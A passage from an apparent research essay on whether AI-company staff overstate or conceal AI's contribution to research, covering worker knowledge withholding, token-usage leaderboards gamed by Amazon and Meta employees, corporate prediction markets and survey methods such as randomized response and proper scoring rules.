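An earlier innovation in Sialkot did save labor, and it met almost no resistance. In 1994 firms began replacing a die that cut one pentagon at a time with one that cut two. Of 24 owners who answered, 23 reported no resistance from cutters, and all 14 who could remember the timing had adopted the die within six months of hearing about it. Few firms changed how they paid cutters, so cutters could earn more per hour with the faster die and had no reason to hide its advantages.

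Workers have sometimes fought labor-saving machines, and the best-known cases involve artisans whose skills were about to become obsolete. A researcher who expects AI to take over research is more like those artisans than like a cutter whose new tool is a little slow. But open resistance to a machine that everyone knows about doesn't show that workers in the same position would lie about what a machine can do.

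### When the work itself trains the replacement

AI gives workers a reason to hide another thing, the records of how they do their jobs, because a company can train a model on them. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, tested how people respond when they learn this. They randomly assigned 1,039 full-time workers in the United States to watch one of two short videos. Both described AI handling customer calls, filing expense reports and making slides, but only the treatment video explained that AI could learn these skills from recordings of people at work.

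More than 80% of the workers said they had knowledge, in areas such as project management or dealing with clients, that their employer had never written down. After the video, the researchers asked about five ways of sharing such knowledge, including written documentation, recorded demonstrations and the prompts that workers had typed into their personal AI accounts. In the control group, an average of 12.8% were unwilling to share. The treatment video raised this by 4.4 percentage points, or about a third.

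The increase is large in relative terms, but most workers still did not refuse. The effect varied with the request. Unwillingness to document one's work rose from 9.7% to 14%, while the change for recorded demonstrations was small enough to be due to chance. Cullen and colleagues also asked whether workers would slow down, do worse work or avoid monitored systems if their employer watched them more closely. A combined measure of these responses rose by 19%, which could also be due to chance.

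All of these answers are about what people said they would do. To observe a real choice, the researchers asked the participants, who earned money by taking surveys, for permission to use their answers to train an AI that could take surveys in their place. About 95% of the control group agreed, and the treatment video lowered this by only 3 percentage points. Participants who had seen the video also asked for more money to take a long survey for the same purpose, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was even smaller when the researchers mentioned that they might use someone else's data if the price was too high.

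AI researchers might react less to the video than these workers did, because they train models and already know that models learn from human work. Or they might react more, because they can see more clearly what their know-how is worth. We can't tell from the experiment which is right, but it does suggest that people talk about withholding more readily than they do it.

### Who owns the recordings

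Cullen and colleagues also built a model of what happens when workers understand the threat. Like the ratchet example, it has two periods. Workers share knowledge in the first, and the firm trains an AI on it. When they negotiate pay again in the second, the firm can fall back on the AI if a worker leaves. A worker then bargains only over what the AI can't do:

second-period wage = *γ* × (*θ* − *α*)

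Here *θ* is the value of the worker's output, *α* is what the AI could produce in the worker's place, and *γ* is the share the worker wins by bargaining. If the AI is at least as good as the worker, the wage falls to zero. A worker who produces $100 and wins a half share earns $50 without AI. An AI that can produce $40 cuts the wage to half of $60, or $30.

The effect depends on who controls the data. Suppose several identical workers have shared everything they know, and data from any one of them is enough to train the AI. Their second-period wages in the model are then:

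| Who controls the data | AI produces $40 | AI produces $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody trains an AI on it | $50 | $50 |
| The firm | $30 | $0 |
| Each worker separately | $30 | $0 |
| All workers jointly | $50 | $60 |

If the firm owns the data, workers have a reason to withhold it in the first period. When they lose nothing by withholding it, they may share nothing, and then everyone, including the firm, is worse off than without AI. If each worker owns and can sell their own data, they no longer gain by withholding it. But no single worker can ask much for data that the firm could get from a colleague. If workers bargain together, the firm can't play them off against each other, and they receive a share of the value the AI adds.

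The figures illustrate the model, and the experiment did not test them. Workers who had seen the treatment video were only asked which arrangements they would like. Individual ownership was the most popular, even though in the model it can leave workers worse off than if the AI did not exist.

The model also shows that withholding knowledge takes effort but barely protects a worker's own wage once colleagues have taught the AI most of what it needs. A researcher whose whole team works in recorded documents and shared code is in much the same position.

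Lying about a tool can make a company's estimate of it wrong, as when the cutter in Sialkot gave a wrong figure for a good die. But if researchers withheld know-how by keeping their best judgment out of the training data, the resulting model would be worse at research, and a low estimate of AI R&D automation would be correct.

### Hiding help from AI

Some office workers now hide their use of AI, mostly because they fear losing credit. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes an employee, Aubrey, who spent more than a year speeding up a medical manufacturing process. Her manager told senior leaders that she had built the improvement in a minute with AI. A few weeks later she received a lukewarm review, and her manager admitted that the episode had counted against her.

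Christoph Riedl, a professor at Northeastern University, reviewed 13 studies across many jobs and consistently found what he calls an "AI penalty." Managers rated work lower once they learned that a chatbot had helped, because they assumed it had done most of the work. Workers could mostly avoid the penalty by keeping control of the central task and explaining exactly what they had done themselves. Oliver Schilke of the University of Arizona found that people who disclose their use of AI also lose some of their colleagues' trust.

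Riedl's review shows that workers have a reason to hide AI use, but not how many do. Cullen and colleagues provide a partial answer. About 60% of their participants had work-related material in personal AI accounts that would be useful to their employer. Among those in the control group with such material, 18% were unwilling to share any of it, and the treatment video raised that figure by about 6 percentage points. Most participants with such material were therefore at least somewhat open to sharing it. Some of the others may have been protecting their privacy rather than their reputation.

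Requiring people to disclose AI use can discourage them from using it. Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas, described engineers who stopped using AI when they had to credit it, because they didn't want a note on their best work saying Claude had helped write it. A low figure for AI use at such a company would be accurate, but it would reflect the disclosure rule as much as what the tools could do.

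An AI penalty would give researchers a material reason, on top of pride, not to credit a model with an important idea. Researchers who gave a model credit could miss out on a promotion if their managers judge work the way those in Riedl's review did. But managers at AI companies may judge it differently, because they sell the product and many of them want staff to rely on it.

### How much of this applies to AI labs?

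Piecework, which accounts for most of the evidence on the ratchet effect, is now very rare in advanced economies, according to IZA World of Labor's *The rise and fall of piecework*. AI companies pay researchers salaries and stock, so there is no piece rate to cut, but they can still respond to a faster method by expecting more work or hiring fewer people. A researcher who reveals that a model can do their job might lose it, while the worker in the factory example would at worst lose the gain from the trick.

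Stock discourages hiding by giving researchers a share in the gains, much as the Lancashire lists did for spinners. But a researcher's share of the gain from any one disclosure is small. If a researcher with $10 million in stock revealed something that raised the company's value by 0.1%, which would be a remarkable discovery, the stock would gain $10,000. The researcher would probably lose more than that from a month out of work. Stock therefore gives staff a good reason to want automation to succeed, but a much weaker reason to volunteer the fact that makes their own role unnecessary.

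MacLeod and Kanemoto's theory suggests that competition for researchers will discourage them from hiding their own talent, but will do less to make them reveal that a model can do their work.

AI companies also know much more about their tools than the owners in Sialkot knew about the die. They build the models, want them to automate research, and keep records of how staff use them. A researcher at Anthropic could hardly conceal that Claude writes most of their code. But The Next Web notes that counting tokens, the small units of text a model processes, measures how much someone used a chatbot, but not what it contributed. A label naming Claude as co-author of some code also doesn't show how much a person shaped it.

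Research taste, the sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, is the hardest thing to check. A skeptical owner in Sialkot could ask for a demonstration and count the pentagons in under three minutes. But if a researcher says a model's ideas are mediocre, checking may take months of experiments, and the researcher may be the one who decides whether to run them.

So far, little in the labs' own figures looks like concealment. Lab researchers have been more optimistic than academics about automating research, and Anthropic's staff have reported large gains from using AI. If researchers are hiding anything, it is probably in their answers about AI's judgment and whether it could replace them, because their jobs are at stake and those answers can't be checked against records. Low estimates would not prove concealment, because current models may really be worse at choosing experiments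 than at writing the code to run them.

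## When do employees overstate what a new technology does?

The cutters in Sialkot played down a tool because it would lower their pay. Many technology workers had the opposite incentive in 2026, because their employers wanted them to use AI and had begun tracking how much they used it.

### Running up the count

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in the year it began tracking their token use on internal leaderboards. According to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, some employees responded by giving unnecessary work to MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building AI agents. "There is just so much pressure to use these tools," one of them told the Financial Times.

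Amazon had told staff that their AI usage would not count in performance reviews. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several employees suspected managers looked at it anyway. One employee admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb a leaderboard after management told them they weren't using AI enough, a complaint that, according to Mediaweek, came up in a performance review. Amazon replied that a group of employees had created the leaderboard, called KiroRank, to show how AI could speed up work, and had never meant to promote usage for its own sake. The company closed it in late May, saying it had achieved its purpose. Some employees thought the real reasons were cheating and cost.

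A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which gave heavy AI users titles such as "Token Legend." Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reported that the company's roughly 85,000 employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The creator took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it.

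Meta had linked AI use to performance reviews more openly than Amazon, though it disputes the extent of the link. Its head of personnel told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January the company introduced bonuses of 200% or more for top performers. 龙, in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, reports that token use was one of hundreds of measures in Meta's performance system. In September, Meta told engineers that it would not judge their impact by token counts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company had always judged people by their contributions, but notes that some employees disagreed.

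According to Shopifreaks' *Meta stops grading employees on how much AI they use* (2026), about two dozen employees sued Meta in July, claiming that its May layoffs had penalized people on medical or parental leave, who could not accumulate any AI usage. Meta denies the claim.

Most of these accounts come from anonymous employees. They show that some people at both companies inflated their usage, but not how many did or how much of the total usage was inflated.

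### What a target does to a measure

A token count can be a reasonable sign of how much work people do with AI, as long as nobody is trying to raise it. Suppose five engineers use 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 million tokens a month, all on useful work. Their manager announces that everyone should reach 40 million. The first three run pointless tasks until they reach the target, and the new figures are 40, 40, 40, 40 and 50. Total usage has risen by 40% without any extra useful work, and the manager can no longer tell which engineers rely on AI and which hardly need it.

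Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which Roytburg states as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Token use is especially tempting to pad because the employer pays for the tokens and an agent can use large numbers of them overnight. In *The Pulse*, Gergely reported similar behavior at Microsoft and Salesforce.

Employees can waste tokens without claiming that AI made them faster. Other cases come closer to overstating the benefit. In a Guardian report described by People Matters, an Amazon employee said an AI agent had saved nearly a week of work on a new feature, but reviewers left dozens of comments on the code. The employee may have believed the claim, since the time savings came before the review. Nobody reported how long the corrections took, so the feature may still have taken less time overall.

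Usage targets can also distort the indirect measures that outsiders use to follow AI R&D automation. According to Meta's September memo, 93% of code changes were made with help from AI agents. Much of that work is probably useful, but the company had spent months pressing engineers to use AI, so the figure partly reflects that pressure. OpenAI has a usage leaderboard too, and Munis reports that the top user went through 210 billion tokens in one week in March. A researcher running large experiments with many agents might need that many, but the token count alone doesn't show whether this user did.

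### Betting on Google's deadlines

Predictions offer a cleaner test of whether employees overrate their company's work, because they eventually turn out right or wrong. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied companies that let employees bet on such predictions. An employee could buy a security that paid one unit of play money if, for example, Google launched a product by the end of the quarter. A price of 0.46 meant that traders as a group gave the launch about a 46% chance. Anyone who thought the chance was lower could profit by selling.

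The draft identifies the third company as Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and building materials. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) call it Firm X in the published version.

| Company | What employees traded on | Reward for trading well | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2005–2007 | Company goals such as user numbers, product quality and deadlines, plus outside news | Raffle tickets for $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Optimistic, mainly about deadlines |
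| Ford, 2010 | Weekly sales of six models, and whether focus groups would like new features | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Optimistic about features, little clear lean on sales |
| Koch, 2008–2013 | The economy, commodity prices and politics | Recognition of the best traders | None overall |

*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier analysis of Google alone, found that traders overpriced outcomes that were good for the company by 10 percentage points. In markets with only two possible outcomes, the good one traded at an average of 46, and its buyers lost an average of 26 points. Employees priced the good outcome as if it had a 46% chance, but it happened about 20% of the time.

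The optimistic bias was strongest in predictions about whether Google would finish projects on time. It was much weaker, and possibly absent, in predictions about product quality and demand. Traders were slightly too pessimistic about how outside news would turn out for Google. Employees who worked on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on its success.

Employees may have placed some of those bets to impress their managers. Google displayed the prices on its internal home page, so employees could make a project look healthier by betting on it. But other evidence suggests sincere optimism. New hires were more optimistic than longer-serving employees, and the bias had disappeared by the end of the two and a half years, even though employees still had as much reason to impress their managers. Cowgill and Zitzewitz conclude that strategic betting, overconfidence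 and inexperience all contributed to the bias.

The bias faded partly because experienced and successful traders bet against it, while people who traded badly tended to stop trading. A staff survey lacks this correction, because someone who thinks a colleague's answer of 4x is far too high can only submit a lower one, and the two count equally.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the markets forecast more accurately than the companies' own experts. The markets' mean squared error, a measure that gives large misses extra weight, was about a quarter lower than the experts' at Google and Ford, and 8 to 9% lower at Koch. The Ford comparison is the most demanding because Ford used its experts' sales forecasts to plan production. It is also the least certain, since it covers only 78 forecasts and a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

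However, the comparison at Google covered only forecasts of demand, where employees showed little bias. It didn't test whether the market was more accurate than a manager's estimate of when a project would be finished. Asking employees how far their lab has automated its own research is more like asking them when a project will be finished, because they are judging their own team's work. The Google results therefore give some reason to trust employees' forecasts in general, but much less reason to trust them about automation.

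### Does owning stock make people optimistic?

When Google's share price rose by 2%, securities tied to good outcomes traded 3 to 4 percentage points higher than on an average day. The effect was clearest the day after the rise and was gone a day later. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute it to changes in mood across the company. If employees had become more confident because they were richer, the effect should have lasted as long as the gain in their wealth.

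The link to the share price doesn't show that employees with more stock were more optimistic, because the study compared traders by job, project and hire date rather than by shareholding. The result for new hires even suggests the opposite. They were the more optimistic group, although staff who had joined before Google listed its shares in 2004 probably owned much more valuable options. Most new hires had come straight from university and may not yet have learned that deadlines at Google were goals more than forecasts.

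Optimism may also lead people to own stock. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite Oyer and Schaefer (2005) and Bergman and Jenter (2007) on how optimistic employees can reduce a company's pay costs. Suppose a company offers a $150,000 salary and options that an outside investor would value at $50,000. A candidate who is enthusiastic about the company might value the options at $80,000 and accept a salary of $120,000 instead. A neutral candidate would turn down the $120,000 offer. The company then has optimistic staff who own stock, even if owning it changes nobody's opinion.

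Larkin and Leider (2012) provide some evidence of this kind of sorting. They found that overconfident employees chose pay schemes that disproportionately rewarded high performance. This shows that people's confidence can affect how they get paid, although these schemes differ from stock, which depends on the performance of the whole company.

The share-price result has more practical use for AI companies. If Anthropic's staff react even somewhat as Google's did, their survey answers could depend on when the survey is run. But nobody has tested whether employees' judgments of their own work move with the share price as their bets on company goals do.

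### Managers and the people doing the work

In the Section survey described earlier, executives reported saving far more time with AI than their staff did. However, *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a larger survey by the consulting firm BCG of nearly 12,000 frontline employees, in which 42% said that using AI regularly saved them eight hours a week. About the same share of executives in the Section survey reported saving more than eight hours. The two surveys reached different people and may have counted regular users differently, so some of the apparent gap between executives and staff could be a difference between heavy and light users.

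Executives also sound more cautious when the question is about money. Platformer cites a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives in which only 12% said AI had both raised their company's revenue and cut its costs, while 56% said they were getting nothing out of it. An executive can believe AI saves eight hours without anyone contradicting the figure, but a claim about revenue can be checked against the accounts. The saved hours may also be real and still not show up in the accounts. Half of BCG's respondents said they weren't putting the time toward more strategic work.

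Some of the highest individual estimates come from senior managers describing other people's work. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive" as a result. Bosworth gave no measurement, and a company's best engineer is not representative of the others. In a memo that April, he also warned staff that token use was not a measure of impact.

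Meta's later plans suggest that its leaders had expected too much too soon. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, reported in August that the AI wasn't good enough, so the company had dropped a reorganization that would have eliminated thousands of jobs. If the report is right, Meta's management corrected its view before acting on it. Employees in the affected jobs might have given a lower estimate of the AI's abilities earlier, but they would have had an obvious interest in doing so.

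Managers don't always welcome that kind of correction. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a prediction market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known failure. The managers may have disliked the bad news, but they may also have known it already, or worried that the forecast would count as inside information about the company's shares. Optimism can also be useful to managers, since people who expect a project to succeed may work harder on it.

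For six quarters, Google had missed a goal of hiring a senior executive, and employees bet heavily that it would miss again. An executive joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing," then announced changes to the plan. Google made the hire that quarter.

None of these surveys asked managers and their own staff about the same piece of work and then checked the answers. They show that estimates can differ by rank, but not which rank's estimates are more accurate.

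### Could the enthusiasts be right?

People inside AI companies had been saying that AI was speeding up their research, while several well-informed outsiders expected a smaller effect than METR later estimated. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier pace, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Treating every enthusiastic employee as biased would have meant discounting the people who were closest to the right answer.

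The outsiders probably underestimated AI's contribution. METR's estimate ranges from about 1.3x to 3x, and Greenblatt's forecast would look reasonable at the low end. At the central estimate of 2x, the forecast would be clearly too low, because METR attributes more than half of the increase to AI, which puts AI's contribution above 1.5x.

Staff can be right that AI makes them more productive and still be wrong about how much. METR's figure makes a large personal gain, such as the 4x in Anthropic's March poll, more believable, but doesn't measure it.

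Employees can be biased and still know more than outsiders. Suppose the true figure is 2x, staff say 2.5x and outside forecasters say 1.2x. The staff are off by 0.5 and the outsiders by 0.8, so replacing the staff's estimate with the outsiders' would remove the self-interest but make the estimate less accurate. Similarly, Google's traders forecast demand better than the experts did, despite working for the company.

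The forecasters' error is therefore a good reason to keep asking staff for their estimates, though it does little to justify accepting those estimates uncritically. A single year of faster-than-expected progress would make almost any optimist look well informed, including those who would have said the same thing in a slow year.

### Overstatement or concealment?

The cutter in Sialkot and the Amazon employee with a busy AI agent both misled their employers about a tool, and much of the difference between them comes from what the employer had already decided. The factory owner was still choosing whether to adopt the die, so a discouraging answer could prevent a change that would cost the cutter money. Amazon had already adopted AI and set a target for using it, so an employee who seemed unimpressed could not reverse the decision and risked looking slow to adapt.

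Employees are therefore most likely to overstate what a tool does once management has committed to it and rewards people for using it, especially if nobody checks what they achieved. The Google markets suggest that people are also likely to overstate when they predict the success of their own projects, even without a target. Workers are more likely to conceal what they know while a decision about jobs or pay is still open and their managers can't easily find out for themselves.

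AI companies decided long ago that their researchers should use the companies' models, but they have not settled which researchers the models should replace. This is another reason to expect employees to give high estimates of how much the models speed up their work and low estimates of how far the models could replace them.

A worker can also exaggerate what they did with AI while hiding how they did it. David Martin, who leads BCG's work on people and organization, told Rogelberg that fearful employees look for an advantage over their peers and become reluctant to discuss how they use AI. Such an employee might also overstate their results, and colleagues who did not know the method could not check the claim by trying it.

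## Can staff be asked and paid in ways that make honest answers more likely?

Whether employees exaggerate or conceal what AI does depends partly on how their employer asks and what they would lose by answering honestly. An AI company can change both. Rewording a questionnaire costs almost nothing, while paying staff for accurate forecasts or guaranteeing their jobs could cost millions of dollars.

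### Better questions

After examining Anthropic's 16-person survey, METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either a lowest option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or a blank where employees could write in any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to say how much access respondents had to the model, and for how long. The company can also check percentages later, because an employee who wrote 2% was badly wrong if a model does replace junior researchers.

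These recommendations are sensible, but nobody has shown how much they would change answers at an AI company. A company could find out by giving half its respondents the old title and half a neutral one. With 130 respondents (65 per group), the test would detect only a large effect, because a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be chance, and with 16 respondents it would be useless.

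Following up on both high and low answers also takes little time. Twenty-minute conversations with all 16 employees would have taken a little over five hours. In a larger survey, the company could contact a random sample of employees who gave high answers and a random sample of those who gave low ones, and ask them all the same questions.

Asking about value as well as speed matters because a few trivial tasks can produce a large speed uplift. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week having AI build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours (120 for the website and 36 for everything else), so the speed uplift is 3.9x, even if AI helped with nothing else and hardly anyone visits the website. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have counted such tasks. But value is harder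 to judge than speed, as the mismatched answers in METR's own survey showed, so a company should ask about both and publish the wording of its questions.

Chan and colleagues suggest asking about each kind of task separately, including how many hours a week AI saves on it. They also warn that researchers who get used to AI may understate how much it helps, because they may expect more before they call a gain meaningful and may forget to count a task once AI has taken it over completely.

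Surveying the same people repeatedly would help reveal such shifts. In August 2025, employees told Anthropic that their use of Claude and their productivity gains had grown two- to threefold in a year, but they were recalling the earlier figure from memory. METR's respondents put their value uplift at 2x in March 2026 and expected 2.5x by March 2027, but their figure of 1.3x for March 2025 was also from memory. METR wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with their later reports. This would test whether their answers are consistent, but a group that always overestimated by half could still pass.

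People might think harder about AI's value if they could lose access to it. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but the question was hypothetical and some answers exceeded the person's whole estimated wage. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance of losing access, and also asking what employers would pay, since the employer gets most of the benefit. If AI doubles the value of someone's work, the company would lose about half of that person's usual output during a month without it.

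Opinions differ on which employees to ask. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research cares more about surveying employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and are interested in AI forecasting than about getting an unbiased sample. These employees would misread fewer questions. But they may also have joined the company because they expect rapid progress, so the company should report their answers separately from everyone else's.

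METR would give priority to managers and productivity researchers, who may be better placed to judge gains across a team. But a manager who wants to hire more people has a reason to give a low figure, and one who told the team to use AI has a reason to give a high one. Productivity researchers have less reason to defend a particular team's results, but at an AI company they usually own company stock, like everyone else.

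### Protecting the person who answers

Better wording won't help an employee who understands the question but is afraid to answer it. Anonymity is the usual remedy, but a 16-person survey that records each respondent's team and seniority does little to hide who they are. Full anonymity also prevents the company from following up or surveying the same people again. An outside firm could solve most of that problem by keeping the list that links names to code numbers.

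A technique called randomized response protects employees even if someone sees their answers. Suppose a company asks 300 researchers whether they privately think its official estimate of AI R&D acceleration is too low. Each rolls a die out of sight. Those who roll 1 or 2 must say yes whatever they think, and the rest answer truthfully. If 160 people say yes, about 100 of them did so because of the die. The other 60 came from the 200 people who answered truthfully, so about 30% of researchers think the figure is too low. In general, if *π* is the chance of a forced yes,

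true share = (recorded share − *π*) / (1 − *π*)

Nobody can tell from a single yes whether that researcher holds the view. About 90 of the 300 do, and all of them say yes, either freely or because of the die. A manager who picked one of the 160 yes answers and assumed that the person held the view would have only a 56% chance of being right.

The protection makes the result less precise. With 300 respondents, the 95% range extends about 8 points either side of the estimate, compared with 5 points if the company had asked directly. With 16 respondents, it extends about 37 points either side.

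Randomized response also depends on people following the die. A nervous researcher who rolls a 1 can still say no, and the more people do this, the more suspicious a yes becomes. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues argue that this makes the method unsuitable for repeated use inside a company. They prefer "hard garbling," in which the survey software changes some no answers to yes. Respondents can't undo the change, but they have to trust whoever runs the software.

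Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling in a phone survey that asked 2,245 workers at two clothing factories in Bangladesh whether their supervisors had harassed them. The software changed about a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes", and the researchers corrected for this afterward. When asked directly, 9.9% of workers reported threatening behavior, 1.5% reported physical harassment, and 1.8% reported sexual harassment. Hard garbling raised these rates by 45%, 290%, and 271%, respectively. Reporting did not increase significantly when the survey left out the names of the worker's supervisor and team, or when the interviewer chatted with workers first.

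*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) also found in laboratory experiments that hard garbling worked better than direct questions. Randomized response did better than the paper's theory predicted, so the theoretical argument against it is weaker in practice. A registered follow-up, *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, is designed to compare higher and lower rates of garbling at several factories.

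AI researchers face far less retaliation than a harassed factory worker might, so the gains would probably be smaller. Boudreau and colleagues also assumed that nobody would falsely accuse a supervisor. An AI company can't assume the equivalent, because some employees may want a high figure to trigger safeguards, and deniability would protect employees who exaggerate as well as those who answer honestly.

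Anonymity removes employees' fear of being identified, but not their interest in the result. An employee who owns company stock still benefits when the average answer favors the company, even if nobody knows how they answered. Anonymity could even make answers worse, because employees no longer risk looking foolish. It is most useful when fear is the main obstacle to an honest answer, such as when employees are asked whether colleagues have pressured them to change an assessment.

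### Paying for accuracy

A company can also give employees a financial reason to be accurate. A scoring rule pays people according to how close their stated probability was to what happened. It is "proper" if people earn the most on average by stating what they really believe. A simple example pays

*S* × (1 − (*o* − *r*)²)

where *r* is the reported probability, *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *S* is the payment for a perfect forecast. For someone who believes the probability is *p*, raising *r* slightly changes the expected payment at a rate of 2*S*(*p* − *r*). That is positive while *r* is below *p* and negative once *r* is above it, so the best report is *p*.

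An outside stake shifts the best report. Suppose an employee believes there is a 40% chance that AI R&D acceleration at the company will reach 2x by the end of next year. They expect a high forecast to hurt the share price, and would lose $1,000 per unit of probability reported, or $100 for every ten percentage points. For someone with $10 million in stock, that means expecting a forecast of 100% to lower the price by 0.01% more than a forecast of zero. If *k* is this loss per unit, the employee now raises *r* only until 2*S*(*p* − *r*) equals *k*, so the best report is

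*r* = *p* − *k*/(2*S*)

| Payment for a perfect forecast | Best report | Average pay per person | Cost for 130 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.30 | $3,750 | $0.49 million |
| $50,000 | 0.39 | $37,995 | $4.9 million |
| $500,000 | 0.399 | about $380,000 | $49 million |

Like *c* in the earlier model of biased reporting, *S* sets how much an employee loses by straying from the truth, but the company can choose *S*. Moving from the first row to the second reduces the error from ten percentage points to one. Moving to the third costs another $44 million and reduces the error by less than one more point. The company could subtract a fixed sum from every payment without changing anyone's best report, but then a bad forecast might leave an employee owing money.

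The method suits ordinary respondents much better than executives. If a senior manager with $10 million in stock expected their forecast to move the price by 1%, *k* would be $100,000. Limiting that manager's error to one percentage point would take an *S* of $5 million.

The formula also assumes that people care only about their average earnings. With *S* at $50,000 and no outside stake, an honest report of 0.4 pays $32,000 if the event happens and $42,000 if it doesn't, for an average of $38,000. A report of 0.5 pays $37,500 either way. A cautious employee might give up $500 on average for certainty and report closer to 0.5.

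Paying for accuracy also does little to correct motivated reasoning. In the experiments on the Texas lawsuit and on auditing, accuracy bonuses did not remove the bias. An employee whose motivated reasoning has led them to sincerely believe 30% will report 30% under any proper scoring rule. Corporate prediction markets are more hopeful. Optimism in Google's market faded as traders gained experience, but those traders saw many outcomes in a short time, while a forecast about a capability threshold might take a year to settle.

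### Who decides whether the forecast came true?

If the company decides which outcome is used to score forecasts, employees earn the most by predicting what it will announce. Suppose a researcher sees a 40% chance that acceleration will reach 2x but only a 10% chance that the company will admit it. Under the scoring rule, the researcher's expected payment is then highest for reporting 10%. The people who make the announcement may also have made forecasts, and could profit by announcing the outcome they predicted.

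If Anthropic had used its August risk report to settle a forecast about whether its July models had crossed the threshold, the answer would have been no. An employee who had forecast 50% or 60% might have lost money, even though METR also thought it plausible that they had crossed it.

An independent party such as METR could settle the forecasts, but it would need a precise question. METR spent 11 weeks studying acceleration at Anthropic and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of about 2x still ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when it included models from other companies. The question "Will acceleration reach 2x?" could therefore be settled either way, whereas "Will METR's central estimate, using these benchmarks and this method, be at least 2x on June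 30?" has a clear answer, though that answer may not capture everything the company wants to know.

Employees would also have to trust a verdict on their forecasts that they might not be able to check. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. The company could show the forecasters its full reasoning, but the public would see only that they had been paid.

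Even an independent judge can't check some answers, such as how much a particular researcher would have achieved last month without AI. A company could randomly assign some tasks to be done without AI and pay staff for accurately predicting the average difference AI makes, but it would face the same reluctance to give up AI that spoiled METR's second trial.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

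In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty when there is no outcome to check. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and predict how everyone else will answer. The method gives high scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted.

For example, a company might ask 200 researchers whether a model has better judgment than a typical junior colleague. Suppose 30% say yes, but the group predicted 20% on average. The main part of each respondent's score is the natural logarithm of the actual share who gave their answer divided by the predicted share. Respondents who said yes get ln(0.30/0.20), or about +0.41, while those who said no get ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13, even though they were the majority. Respondents also get points for predicting the shares accurately.

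In theory, the method works because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than others do. Someone who privately rates the model highly will therefore expect more colleagues to say yes than the group predicts. Saying yes is then their best way to earn a high score, even if they know they are in the minority.

Some of the method's assumptions are hard to meet inside a company. *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research* (Prelec, 2019) lists one of them, that respondents care only about their score, but employees who own stock or fear for their jobs care about other things too. Which answer scores best also depends on whether colleagues are honest, so a group that agreed on a convenient answer could defeat the method. And if all 200 researchers sincerely overrate the model, the method will reward them for saying so, because it tests whether people report their real opinions,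 not whether those opinions are right.

Experiments have had mixed results. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec asked participants which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. They had invented a third of the items, so they could detect false claims of recognition. Participants became more truthful as they received feedback on their earnings. Other researchers also found support for the Bayesian truth serum in large online experiments with coin flips and dice rolls, where they knew roughly what honest answers should add up to.

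*Incentives in surveys* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, 2022) found that paying people in a way meant to encourage honesty made no difference to their answers to ordinary questions about health and well-being. When the survey suggested an answer in advance, the payments reduced the influence of that suggestion on answers about well-being. They could therefore help in a survey like Anthropic's, whose wording hinted at the expected answer, but rewording the survey would be much cheaper.

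*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) reports the most relevant test, because it asked people to admit things that might make them look bad, but its results are the least encouraging. The study randomly assigned 877 people to answer with or without the truth serum. The researchers expected the truth serum groups to agree more with socially undesirable statements, but those groups agreed less. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to show that the money was real, made no significant difference.

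That result is inconclusive. The largest possible bonus was £1, and Neville and Williams couldn't check what people really thought, so they treated agreement with an embarrassing statement as a sign of honesty. But even with a larger bonus, employees would have to trust a formula that most of them have never seen. A survey would also take longer, because respondents would have to make a prediction for every question, and many people already complained of fatigue in METR's much simpler survey. An AI company would learn more by spending the money on a bigger sample and on questions whose answers it could check later.

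### Job guarantees

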